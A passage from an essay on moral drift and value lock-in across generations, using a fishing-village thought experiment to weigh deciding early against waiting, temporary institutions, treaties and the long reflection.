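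Passing on the decision can also go wrong if each generation wants to wait a little longer than its parents would like. Suppose values move steadily in one direction, so that the loss from drift is 0.018 after one generation and four times as much, 0.072, after two. If the founders' children decide, their loss from ignorance is 0.08. They would prefer to let their own children decide, which would reduce their total loss to 0.058. But the founders' grandchildren would rather leave the decision to the great-grandchildren, because their own loss would then be 0.038 instead of 0.040. That would raise the loss to 0.092 by the standards of the founders' children. The founders' children therefore decide immediately and accept a loss of 0.08, although both they and the grandchildren would have done better if the grandchildren had decided. A binding deadline for the grandchildren would solve the problem,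 but somebody would have to enforce it.

Real villagers couldn't measure any of these quantities, and someone else might make the irreversible choice for them while they waited. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, draw a related contrast between urgent reforms, which people should carry out as soon as possible, and patient ones, which may take a very long time. They think urgency makes more sense if people now have unusual control over the long-run future. If MacAskill is right about AI, people may be able to wait only if they act soon to keep the decision open.

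### Middle courses

Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The village might entrench free speech, elections and the right to refuse modification, and leave everything else to later generations. Schmidt and Barrett similarly favour institutions that are "better at getting better", for example by allowing experiments and learning from the results.

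Procedures aren't neutral, since the founders must decide who may vote and what counts as a fair argument. An election would also be meaningless if parents or a dictator had designed every voter to agree, so the entrenched procedures would have to include limits on modifying people's dispositions. Courts would normally enforce these limits, but judges' dispositions can change too. An AI guardian might be more reliable, but it would need its own fixed understanding of a free election, and a mistake in that understanding could last as long as the guardian.

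MacAskill advises keeping options open by making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. He suggests that they lapse after, say, 20 years unless people reauthorise them, and cites Jefferson as a forerunner. His main example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

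A temporary treaty between the two fishing villages might ban inherited changes to moral dispositions for 20 years. Each village would have to let the other inspect its clinics, and each might be tempted to cheat if it expected the other to. MacAskill sees a similar prisoner's dilemma between countries that might agree to slow AI development. He thinks cooperation is more likely if the countries deal with each other repeatedly and can detect cheating. Even if everyone obeyed the treaty, the villagers might lose the wish to use the options it kept open, as Steve lost his wish for the antidote.

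A more ambitious proposal is the long reflection, which Toby Ord discusses in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy it, then deliberate for a long time before making irreversible choices. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* likewise recommends handing the future to a good process instead of imposing present values. On this view, once nobody can destroy the world with AGI, people can take as long as they need.

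Drift makes that last claim doubtful. With the founders' original numbers, waiting ten generations brings the loss to 0.20, which is worse than deciding at the start. The wait would remove almost all of the founders' ignorance, but the people making the decision would agree with them much less. A long reflection would therefore need strict limits on deep moral modification throughout.

The reflection would also need nearly everyone to comply. If 200 countries each had an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules in a given decade, the chance that all of them complied would be only about 13%. An alliance of the strongest countries, or a world government, might be able to stop the rest from settling space or redesigning their children. But an enforcer strong enough to do that could also refuse to give up power when the reflection was supposed to end.
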